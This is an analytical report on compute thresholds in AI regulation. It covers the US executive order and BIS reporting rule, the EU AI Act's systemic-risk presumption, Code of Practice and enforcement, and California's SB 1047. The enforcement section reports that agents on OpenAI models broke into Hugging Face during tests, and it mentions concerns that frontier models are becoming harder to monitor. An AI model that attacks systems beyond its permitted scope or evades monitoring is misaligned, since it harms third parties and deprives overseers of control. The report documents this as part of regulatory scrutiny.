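The commitments Smith mentioned date from 21 July 2023, when Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to a list of promises they had negotiated with the White House. These included testing models internally and externally before release, sharing information about risks, protecting unreleased model weights and developing ways to mark AI-generated content. Other companies joined in September. Proskauer's *President Issues Sweeping Executive Order to Manage Risks of AI* (2023), a law firm's summary of the order, describes the order as building on these commitments.

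The commitments had no compute threshold. Several applied to models more powerful overall than any already released, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. No statute required companies to sign, and the document set no penalty for breaking a promise. The companies intended the promises to last until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

In its August 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, OpenAI praised the executive order and said that it had "signed on" to it with "voluntary commitments". But OpenAI had signed the July 2023 list of commitments, three months before the order existed. A company cannot sign on to an executive order, which is signed by the President and directs federal agencies. Those agencies may then impose duties on companies whether they agree or not.

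The letter's wording makes the federal approach sound voluntary, but Commerce had already made reporting compulsory by then. On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's 90-day deadline, BIS had sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop the models in question. An OpenAI official could reasonably have seen the order as the next stage of the commitments the company had already joined, because both the commitments and section 4.2 dealt with red-team testing and the protection of model weights, and the administration and Smith treated them as parts of one programme.

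The letter is therefore good evidence that OpenAI was content to be associated with the order, but weaker evidence that it supported mandatory reporting above 10^26 operations, because OpenAI chose to describe the voluntary mechanism instead.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

The January survey was conducted only once. In September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to make reporting regular. *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) described it as a "new mandatory reporting requirement". The public had until 11 October to comment.

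Under the rule, a company would have had to email BIS each quarter if it had conducted a training run above 10^26 operations or acquired a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them, 14 days to complete an incomplete answer, and seven days to clarify an unclear one. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq (2024), a company that failed to notify BIS could have faced compelled disclosure or criminal prosecution.

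BIS also added to the order's three subjects "other information pertaining to the safety and reliability" of the models, or to activities or risks that raised national security concerns. The notice describes this as mandated by the order, but the order lists only three subjects. A company worried about open-ended questions would have had more reason to object to this addition than to the threshold.

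The rule counted a multiplication and an addition (A × B + C), which chips usually perform together, as two operations. Counting them as one would have halved the total, so a company could have reported a run of 1.8 × 10^26 operations as 0.9 × 10^26 and avoided the rule. BIS also defined training as any process by which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning, but left unclear whether developers should add pre-training and later fine-tuning together when applying the threshold.

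BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds at the time, all of them well resourced. It noted that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of "all or virtually all models in use". The threshold targeted the next generation of models, and the quarterly notices were mainly meant to let the government know when those models were coming.

### Comments on the rule

On the closing date, three large trade associations submitted comments, all concentrating on the burden of reporting. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2024), whose members have included Google and Meta, asked for reports once or twice a year and for 60 days to answer follow-up questions. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA, 2024), which represents nearly 400 companies, also wanted reports once or twice a year, while the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) wanted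 them once a year. All three were worried about confidentiality. CCIA and the Chamber asked BIS to exempt the reports from freedom of information requests, and SIIA asked whether it would. CCIA and SIIA both thought email was not secure enough for such sensitive material.

All three associations reasonably complained that the reporting would take more work than the government estimated, though none gave a figure. BIS had estimated 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, or about 333 hours each if there were 15 companies. That is the minimum average, not the maximum BIS expected, as the Chamber called it, because fewer companies would have had to share the same total. With five companies, the average would have been 1,000 hours. Even ten times the 333-hour average would have been less than two years of one employee's time, a small expense for a developer spending more than $100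 million on the compute for a single model. SIIA added that the schedule might burden start-ups, but the rule would have applied only to start-ups that passed the same thresholds.

None of the three associations disputed the 10^26 figure, though the Chamber did not discuss it. CCIA and SIIA asked for consistent rules on how to count operations and recommended the Frontier Model Forum's principles. SIIA also explained what compute thresholds would need to "fulfill their objectives". Trade associations were less friendly to state bills in the same period, probably because the order only required companies to report.

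The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank, criticized the threshold more sharply. In its *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Rule* (2024), ITIF preferred the approach in NIST's draft guidelines of July 2024, which assessed risk by evaluating a model's capabilities. ITIF accepted that the link between capability and harm can be unclear, but thought capability evaluation was a far better starting point than "relying on compute power alone". This objection applies to how the order decided who must report, since compute was the only test for a model, but the order also required companies above the threshold to report their test results.

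SIIA's comment also asked BIS to let companies explain how their safety frameworks were changing. It said that asking whether a company had the right safeguards in place would often be better than focusing on "the concept of a 'pause'", which suggests that the January survey had asked companies about pausing development or deployment. Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety plans both provided for such a pause at the time, so SIIA was asking the government to pay less attention to the commitments that gave those plans their force. However, SIIA wrote for hundreds of members, so its letter cannot be attributed to either company.

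Hugging Face (2024), which hosts open models, prepared its own comment. It is unclear from the associations' letters whether OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or Microsoft also wrote separately, so their silence can't be assumed. The associations could have used their letters to attack the threshold, but they focused on deadlines, paperwork and security.

### The revocation and the 2025 Action Plan

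BIS did not finalise the rule before the change of administration. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, still listed it as a proposal in mid-November. Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on his first day back in office, and AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* now marks it as defunct. Three days after the revocation, he signed another order directing officials to review agency actions taken under the old one and to suspend or rescind any that hindered American leadership in AI.

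The Defense Production Act did not change, and a president could use it again to demand similar reports, but the instruction to Commerce and the reporting threshold were no longer in effect.

The developers soon had a formal opportunity to ask for the reporting threshold to be restored. In February 2025 the Trump administration invited proposals for a national AI Action Plan, and several developers published their submissions in March. Anthropic asked the government to build up its ability to test powerful models for national security risks and to tighten export controls on chips. OpenAI proposed a voluntary partnership between the federal government and AI companies, and asked for relief from state AI laws. Google wanted federal law to override state laws on frontier models, an idea that Congress and the White House later took up.

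None of the three companies made restoring compulsory reports above 10^26 operations a main recommendation. Anthropic's recommendations came closest to the purpose of section 4.2, since federal testers would have learned directly what the companies had previously had to report. OpenAI emphasized a voluntary arrangement, which is consistent with how it had described the order in August 2024. These priorities are not evidence that the companies had opposed the threshold while it was in force, and the administration that had just revoked Biden's order would have been unlikely to grant a request to revive it.

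## The EU AI Act's presumption of systemic risk

The European Union has kept its compute threshold, although the United States has dropped its federal one. The AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, so it also binds the American developers that no longer report to the Commerce Department. Its threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of Biden's figure, and companies whose models exceed it have duties that go well beyond reporting. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft all lobbied in Brussels while legislators were writing the Act, but they mostly argued about whether it should regulate general-purpose models at all and said little in public about the threshold.

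### How the Act classifies a model

The Act imposes its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". It defines this as a risk that is specific to the most capable models and has a significant impact on the EU market, because of either the models' reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model is in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models.

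The European Commission's *Article 51* requires assessors to measure capabilities with technical tools, indicators and benchmarks, but the 10^25 presumption shifts the burden of proof. The provider has to show that its model does not belong in the category, whereas the Commission would otherwise have to show that the model was among the most capable.

The definition of high-impact capabilities changes with the state of the art, but the compute threshold stays fixed until someone amends it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that the category covers the most advanced models "at that point in time", so the models it includes may change. When the EU's institutions agreed on the threshold in December 2023, the Commission expected it to capture GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. A model trained with 1.5 × 10^25 operations in 2026 may be far behind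 the leading systems, but it would still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities.

The presumption also applies regardless of a developer's finances. A run of 1.2 × 10^25 operations costs about $17 million at the $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier for an H100 chip. A start-up with no revenue that paid for such a run would face the same presumption as Google. SB 53's heavier duties, by contrast, depend on revenue.

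The Commission can designate a model below 10^25 FLOP if it has equivalent capabilities or impact, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* reproduces. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set, compute, benchmark results and the number of users. One study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre proposes making the number of users a key indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. The Commission can use designation to cover efficient models such as DeepSeek's, which the law firm Pinsent Masons discusses as a difficulty for the FLOP threshold, but it has to make the case itself.

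### Notification and the right to contest

Article 52 gives developers two weeks to notify the Commission, starting when a model meets the condition or when it becomes known that it will. The second trigger matters because 20,000 H100s can perform 10^25 operations in about two weeks. If the period started only when a model crossed the threshold, a developer could finish training one slightly above it before having to notify the Commission.

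Pinsent Masons notes that, under the Act's recitals, providers should know in advance whether a model will meet the compute threshold, since large training runs take considerable planning. It is less clear when a plan becomes firm enough to trigger the duty to notify. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues proposed that the notification period should start when a developer commits resources to pre-training. They also asked for clearer guidance on what counts as reasonable certainty. According to PPC Land, the notification must include the estimated compute and how it was calculated.

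A provider that disagrees with the classification can submit arguments with its notification, but Article 52 requires it to show that the model "exceptionally" does not present systemic risks because of its specific characteristics. According to Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a law firm's blog, the Commission's guidelines require these arguments to concern the model's capabilities. Test scores well below those of the leading models should therefore help a provider's case, but evidence of its small revenue should not.

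A model presumed to pose systemic risk keeps that classification while the Commission considers the provider's arguments against it, and afterwards if the Commission rejects them. A provider whose model the Commission designated by decision can request a reassessment, but only after six months and only for new reasons. The Commission must also publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets.

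### The duties above the threshold

Every provider of a general-purpose model has to document it, give information to businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Article 55 adds four duties for models with systemic risk. The provider has to:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial (red-team) testing;
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level;
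- record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure with adequate cybersecurity.

Biden's order required companies to report their test results, but Article 55 requires them to run the tests and act on the risks they find. The article is less strict than the licensing Altman proposed to the Senate in 2023, because a provider does not need the Commission's approval before releasing a model.

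The threshold matters more to developers that release open models, because the Act exempts them from some documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk. Meta reported using 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which it released openly in 2024, so the presumption covers that model.

A harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, would give providers that follow it a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026 the Commission had not requested one for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that the Parliament keeps updated. The Commission instead points providers to the Code of Practice, which gives signatories a recognised method of compliance but no legal presumption.

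### Counting compute and modified models

The Commission published guidelines on 18 July 2025, two weeks before the duties began to apply. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final texts, shows that the threshold for counting a model as general-purpose rose from 10^22 operations in the draft to 10^23 in the final version. On the same cost assumptions, this raised the cost of the compute needed to reach the threshold from about $14,000 to about $139,000. The change helped small developers and did not affect the 10^25 presumption, which the Act itself sets.

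An annex explains how to count training compute. The Act adds up pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, so a developer can cross the threshold without a very large pre-training run. For example, a developer that uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training, 1 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data and 2 × 10^24 for reinforcement learning has a total of 1.1 × 10^25, so the presumption applies. It would not apply if only pre-training counted, as Heim and Koessler recommended. The Commission allows a 30 per cent margin of error, so a developer whose best estimate is 9 × 10^24 could have a true total above or below the threshold.

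The Commission considers a model's lifecycle to begin with its large pre-training run and treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. A provider therefore cannot restart the compute count by renaming an updated version. Smaller versions that a provider derives from a larger model also qualify as general-purpose if the larger one did, according to Technology's Legal Edge.

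A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The European Commission expects few companies to meet this condition, according to its *General FAQ*. If the company can't find out how much compute the original took, the threshold for a model with systemic risk is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. That much compute would cost about $4.6 million. For models without systemic risk, the new provider's duties cover only the modification. A company that exceeds the threshold when modifying a model with systemic risk takes on all the systemic-risk duties, including notification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

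The one-third rule has an odd effect on the largest models. If the original model took 6 × 10^25 operations to train, another company could use 1.9 × 10^25 to modify it without becoming a provider, but would have to notify the Commission if it used the same amount to train its own model. Few companies would have had a reason to fine-tune on that scale in 2025, but the gap could matter more as post-training uses more compute.

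### The Commission's power to change the number

Article 51 requires the Commission to amend the threshold when necessary to reflect the state of the art. It would do so through a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member states, objects within three months. Either body can extend that period to six months. California's legislature would have to pass another bill to change the basic figure in SB 53.

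The Act gives two examples of developments that might justify changing the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while more efficient hardware might be a reason to raise it, so that the category covers only the most advanced models. The Commission can also add benchmarks and indicators, which would bring the test closer to the capability levels in the developers' own safety frameworks.

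The threshold was unchanged in the consolidated text on the Commission's website, dated 27 July 2026. The amendments that took effect that day delayed the duties for high-risk AI systems but left those for general-purpose models in place, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains. Erben and colleagues, including Lennart Heim, proposed that regulators and expert groups regularly review the threshold. The Commission chose scientists with expertise in measuring compute for its scientific panel, which it appointed in June 2026. But the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, an account of the panel's discussions on 23 November, does not list the threshold among the panel's work areas. The panel was concentrating on evaluations and on particular risks, such as cyberattacks and loss of control.

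### Lobbying against a high-risk label, 2022–2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. A system for screening job applicants would be "high-risk", for example, and its provider would have to meet strict requirements. It had no chapter on general-purpose models. As the Parliament and the member states amended the proposal, they considered whether a model that could serve many high-risk purposes should have to meet those requirements itself. No draft yet contained a compute presumption, so the companies' lobbying in this period is not evidence of their views on the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

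OpenAI argued in a September 2022 paper to EU officials that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although customers could use it in high-risk ways. TIME obtained the paper through a freedom of information request and published it in June 2023. By then the Parliament had dropped the idea of treating general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk and had written a shorter list of duties for "foundation models", an earlier term for roughly the same systems. TIME also reported that Microsoft and Google had lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that use a model for a high-risk purpose, rather than on its developer.

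The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, gives a similar account. It reports that DeepMind lobbied against the high-risk label and that Google wanted regulation to apply further down the value chain. It also reports that OpenAI tried to delay transparency requirements and limit its liability, and that Meta opposed strict duties for general-purpose models and wanted exemptions for open-source ones. The evidence is strongest for OpenAI, because its own paper is public. For Google's and Meta's arguments, the Institute relies partly on a Politico article from 2025, when the companies were disputing the Code of Practice. The Institute found no public information on the Act from Anthropic or xAI.

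In May 2023, Altman recommended licensing to the Senate. Eight days later, he said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but might stop operating in Europe if it could not, a suggestion he withdrew within days. The two positions are fairly easy to reconcile because the Parliament's draft covered foundation models of every size, while Altman wanted to regulate only the most capable ones. A threshold would have met part of his objection, but OpenAI would still have been above it.

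### Mistral and the national governments

In the autumn of 2023, negotiators turned to a tiered system with light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for the most capable. They needed a way to identify the upper tier, and compute was the easiest criterion to measure. The strongest public resistance at this stage came from European governments and start-ups, not the American companies.

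The French start-up Mistral, founded that spring, argued that the law should regulate products rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who had become a Mistral adviser and shareholder, made the case in Paris, and the German start-up Aleph Alpha lobbied in Berlin. In November the French, German and Italian governments opposed binding rules for foundation models and nearly stopped the negotiations. In a joint paper they proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish "model cards" describing their models, at first with no sanctions for breaking the codes.

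The three governments objected to the whole tier and did not propose a different threshold. On 8 December, after about three days of talks, the negotiators agreed on binding rules, with the 10^25 presumption as the entry to the upper tier. The compromise benefited Mistral somewhat, since its models were then well below the threshold and the heavier duties fell on its American competitors. Macron still criticised the agreement a few days later, warning that Europe would regulate things it no longer produced. After Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft in February 2024, some members of the Parliament complained that a company that had asked for leniency as Europe's independent champion was now working with an American firm it was meant to rival.

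### The Code of Practice

The Act left the details of compliance to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all general-purpose models. The chapter on safety and security applies only to models with systemic risk, so the 10^25 presumption largely determines which providers need it. Under that chapter, a provider commits to write a safety framework, assess its models before release, bring in outside evaluators in most cases, and report to the AI Office. The assessments must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

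*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists the main signatories. The reasons in the table come from the companies' announcements and their executives' remarks in July 2025.

| Company | Choice | Stated reasons |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Signed | Signing reflected its commitment to offer Europeans capable and secure models; it made its signature depend on formal approval of the published text |
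| Anthropic | Signed | The Code advanced transparency, safety and accountability, and its safety frameworks resembled Anthropic's own policy |
| Google | Signed | The Code might help Europeans get access to good AI tools, but departures from copyright law, slow approvals and exposure of trade secrets could hold back European AI |
| Microsoft | Signed | Its president, Brad Smith, wanted to find a way to be supportive and welcomed the AI Office's direct contact with industry |
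| Amazon | Signed | Gave little public explanation |
| xAI | Signed the safety and security chapter only | It supported AI safety, but considered other parts harmful to innovation and the copyright rules an overreach |
| Meta | Refused | The Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the Act |

None of these explanations depends on the compute threshold. Google criticised both the Code and the Act when it signed, so its signature doesn't show that it approved of either. The companies also had a practical reason to sign, because signatories would benefit from a lighter burden and more legal certainty, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow* (2025). OpenAI later asked California to accept the Code as a way of complying with the state's rules.

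xAI's partial signature is more informative, because the company accepted the chapter that the threshold triggers and refused the two that apply to every general-purpose model. Its quarrel was with copyright and disclosure. Meta's refusal is harder to interpret. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, said that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", which is a complaint about EU policy in general, but his specific objection was that the Code demanded more than the Act. Meta's own safety framework covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons, so the Code would have added loss of control and manipulation to the risks it had to assess. Kaplan did not give that as a reason.

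In its guidelines, the Commission tells providers that do not sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, such as Meta, to show how else they comply with Article 55 and to expect more requests for information.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026).

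The AI Office has few staff for this work. A Commission official told Soares that the Office had 145 staff, including 34 in regulation and compliance and 38 in AI safety. The Commission has proposed 38 more, subject to the 2027 budget. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the Office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models. A compute threshold helps the Office identify those providers only to the extent that it still separates them from the rest.

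The first formal requests for information went out on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents providers of general-purpose models. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, which must be wrong because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the requests on 26 August. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the Commission was asking how developers protected their models from theft by humans or AI, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release.

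Reports differ on how many companies received the information requests. Euractiv counted more than 30 for the copyright questions alone, while *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesman gave more than 30 as the total. Virkkunen's October figures are closer to the spokesman's. In TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*, she said that about ten companies with the most advanced models had received questions on safety and about 20 on copyright. She had told Euractiv that the Commission left out some providers with which it was already in close contact, so the ten do not include every provider above the threshold. According to Mätzler, providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55, so the classification has already affected what companies have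 to answer.

Virkkunen confirmed in October that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the recipients. Both companies had admitted that their models attacked other organisations during tests. In the best-known case, in July, agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that the Commission had sent the two companies further questions on 6 November. She said they had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press and lacked an overall picture. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had affected Europe. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, it also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor.

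Both companies faced this scrutiny despite having signed the Code, and the incidents explain it better than their position on the law does. Virkkunen suggested that developers' warnings about AI wiping out humanity might be marketing, and said that a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*.

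By early December 2026 the Commission had announced no fines under these rules, and no provider appears to have said publicly that it had contested the presumption. A provider could have done so privately, because it sends its arguments to the Commission with its notification and neither document has to be public. The Commission's list of models with systemic risk would be indirect evidence of a challenge if it omitted a model whose developer had reported more than 10^25 operations.

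The Commission also depends on providers for the compute count. According to Uuk, in November 2026 a group of civil society organisations, researchers and members of the Parliament asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check providers' claims about their compute and test results. Erben and colleagues had suggested checking compute by comparing estimates made in different ways, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large clusters. The AI Office has since opened a whistleblower channel.

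## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

In February 2024, State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill, including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The state Senate passed it 32 to 1 in May and the Assembly approved it in late August, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In signed letters about the bill, OpenAI did not mention the compute threshold and Anthropic accepted its starting value. Google, Meta and Microsoft also wrote to lawmakers.

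### How the trigger changed

The 20 March version covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in Biden's executive order. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well as such a model on common benchmarks (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024). For example, it would have covered a model trained with only 4 × 10^25 operations if its training methods were 2.5 times as efficient as those behind a typical 10^26 model. This clause served roughly the same purpose as effective compute in the companies' safety plans. It would also have covered models trained with less compute each year, because better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given score.

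By early June, amendments had narrowed the bill by removing the performance clause and adding a cost test. To be covered, a model now had to use more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted that the most advanced models of the time had used roughly a tenth of the required compute. Even the largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in July 2024, met neither test. It used 3.8 × 10^25 operations, which would cost about $53 million at the $2 an hour and 40 per cent utilisation assumed earlier.

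Early versions of the bill also let a developer avoid most of the duties by certifying, under penalty of perjury, that it had ruled out hazardous capabilities in a planned model. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that nobody can test a model before training it, and concluded that the rule would stop developers from training frontier models. This was an exaggeration, since a developer without the exemption could still train a model if it adopted the required safeguards. The Assembly committee removed the exemption in June, reasoning that the bill treated advanced models above a certain compute threshold as inherently risky, so it made little sense to exempt some of them. After that, no test result could exempt a model from the bill, whereas a provider in the EU can at least argue that its model lacks high-impact capabilities.

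The committee also changed the rule for fine-tuned models. Previously, a company took over responsibility for a model if it fine-tuned it with more than 25 per cent of the original training compute. The committee replaced this with a fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations. Below that threshold, the original developer had to account for the risks of the fine-tuned version, even if someone else had made it.

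The committee itself doubted that developers could do this. OpenAI had said that its models' behaviour began to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens. Leaked and possibly unreliable figures put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens, 65 million times as many. Someone might therefore make a safe model dangerous with far less compute than the amount that would make them responsible for it. The problem was most serious for developers of open models, who cannot control what others do with the weights.

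### Who could change the number

Wiener's bill proposed a state regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Under the June amendments, the Division would have updated both compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. A five-member board with seats for academia, the AI industry and the open-source community would have supervised it. The updates had to reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted standards. If the Division adopted no regulation, the original thresholds would have stayed in force.

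Only the legislature could change the $100 million test, apart from an annual inflation adjustment, so the Division had limited power to extend the bill. On the same price assumptions, $100 million buys about 7.2 × 10^25 operations, so lowering the compute threshold below that would have added no models. If rental prices had halved, $100 million would have bought 1.44 × 10^26 operations, and a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 would have fallen outside the bill even with the compute threshold unchanged. The committee accepted that the legislature might have to act if costs fell and models of that size proved dangerous.

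Anthropic wanted to abolish the Division and give the power to change the threshold to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state government. Under its proposal, the agency could raise the threshold, narrowing the bill as people learned more about the risks of large models, but could not lower it.

In August the legislature abolished the Division and gave the agency the power to revise the definition of a covered model. In its *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), the trade association NetChoice still complained that it was unclear which models the bill would cover. Earlier in August the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) had objected to the bill as a whole because it expected the bill to create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for the industry.

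### Duties and penalties

The June version would have required a developer, before training a model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol (SSP), the bill's name for a safety framework. The SSP had to identify tests for dangerous capabilities, describe when the developer would shut the model down, and be detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. After training, the developer would have had to assess the model and add safeguards before using or releasing it. From 2028, the developer would also have needed a certificate from an accredited auditor.

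The bill would have prohibited the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered harm on that scale from a model that autonomously did what would be a serious or violent felony if a human did it. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing the state's permission to release a model.

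Critics often called the standard impossible, saying developers would have to prove or guarantee that no use of a model could cause a catastrophe, according to Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill*. The bill at that point required "reasonable assurance", which it defined as less than full or practical certainty. A letter circulated by the start-up investor Y Combinator and signed by more than 130 founders claimed that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse, but the criminal risk was perjury, for developers who lied to the state about a model's design or testing, as The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) explained.

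The bill also regulated the owners of large computing clusters, using the executive order's threshold of 10^20 operations per second. If a customer bought enough computing to train a covered model, the bill required the owner to identify the customer and find out what it was doing, keep records for seven years, and be able to shut the training down. It also required cluster owners and developers that sold access to covered models to publish uniform prices, a rule that had little to do with catastrophic risk.

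The Attorney General could ask a court to order the deletion of a model. The June version also allowed penalties of up to 10 per cent of the model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, at the $139 million estimated earlier, the maximum fine would have been at least $14 million for the first violation and $42 million for each one after that. A developer with billions in revenue could have paid these fines and would probably have feared deletion more.

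### Letters from Google, Meta and Microsoft

For several months the largest developers mostly let trade associations such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress argue for them. That changed in June, according to *Big Tech and the little guy*, an edition of Politico's California newsletter (Korte and Gardiner, 2024). Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to Wiener on 25 June, the first time the company had publicly criticised a state AI bill. Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, Alice Friend, wrote to Assembly members and the governor's office the same month.

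Sherman argued that the bill would discourage developers from releasing open models by making them liable for events they could not prevent, which would hurt start-ups that rely on those models. He also told Wiener that there were "no existing benchmarks" for the safety testing the bill required, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. Anthropic made a similar point a month later, but concluded that each company should write its own SSP and learn from experience.

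Wiener replied, correctly, that the bill did not cover start-ups or ban open-source releases, but neither point answered Sherman's argument. The bill's $100 million cost test exempted start-ups from developers' duties, but it would not have helped a start-up whose supplier stopped publishing open models. It is uncertain how many releases the bill would have prevented. Meta had not yet released a model large enough for the bill to cover, so its complaint concerned future models.

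Google claimed the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions for AI development and deployment", The Markup reported. Friend argued that the bill would hamper innovation without doing much about known risks. In the passages journalists quoted from their letters, Google and Meta discussed liability, testing, open models and the state's economy, but not the 10^26 threshold. Those passages are evidence that both companies opposed the bill, but not of their views on the threshold.

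Microsoft also sent lawmakers a long letter. The Markup counted the company among the bill's opponents but did not quote its arguments. It noted that all three companies had said little about the bill's whistleblower protections, which lawmakers had expanded after OpenAI and Google employees complained that their employers could silence them. Google declined to comment on those provisions.

### Anthropic's terms for supporting the bill

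Anthropic was not on the June list of registered positions. On 23 July its state policy lead, Hank Dempsey, sent a "support if amended" letter to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee. Anthropic (2024) did not support the bill as it stood, but promised to do so if the legislature adopted all of the company's proposed changes. It said it might or might not support the bill if only some were adopted.

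Anthropic thought companies lacked adequate incentives to manage catastrophic risks. It accepted what it called the bill's "safety core", which was that frontier developers should have a safety and security protocol (SSP), be honest with the public about how it works, and have a reason to make it effective. Anthropic had by then applied its own Responsible Scaling Policy to two major product launches, and it thought having such a policy was a reasonable burden for any company that could afford to train a covered model.

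In its letter on the bill, Anthropic accepted 10^26 operations and $100 million as the initial threshold. Elsewhere it described covered models by cost alone, which suggests it regarded the threshold mainly as a way to identify companies with enough money to comply.

Anthropic also proposed that a fine-tuned model count as new if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million or 10 per cent of the cost of the original, whichever was greater. Anthropic said this would be more predictable and would limit the duties to larger companies. But for many models the threshold would have been lower than the one in the June text. For an original trained with 10^26 operations at a cost of $139 million, 10 per cent is about $14 million, which buys 10^25 operations. A company that fine-tuned this model with 2 × 10^25 operations would have become responsible for the result under Anthropic's proposal, but not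 under the June text. The two thresholds are equal for an original trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. For smaller originals, Anthropic's proposal would have relieved the original developer of responsibility after less fine-tuning.

Anthropic most wanted changes to the bill's enforcement provisions. As drafted, the bill let the state sue a company for an inadequate safety and security protocol, with large penalties, even if nobody had been harmed. Anthropic thought this was premature. Its leaders had spent months on their own policy, and applying it to the first product launch had still uncovered many ambiguities. Anthropic also worried that a new agency with no experience building frontier models might require ineffective measures or use its broad powers for political ends.

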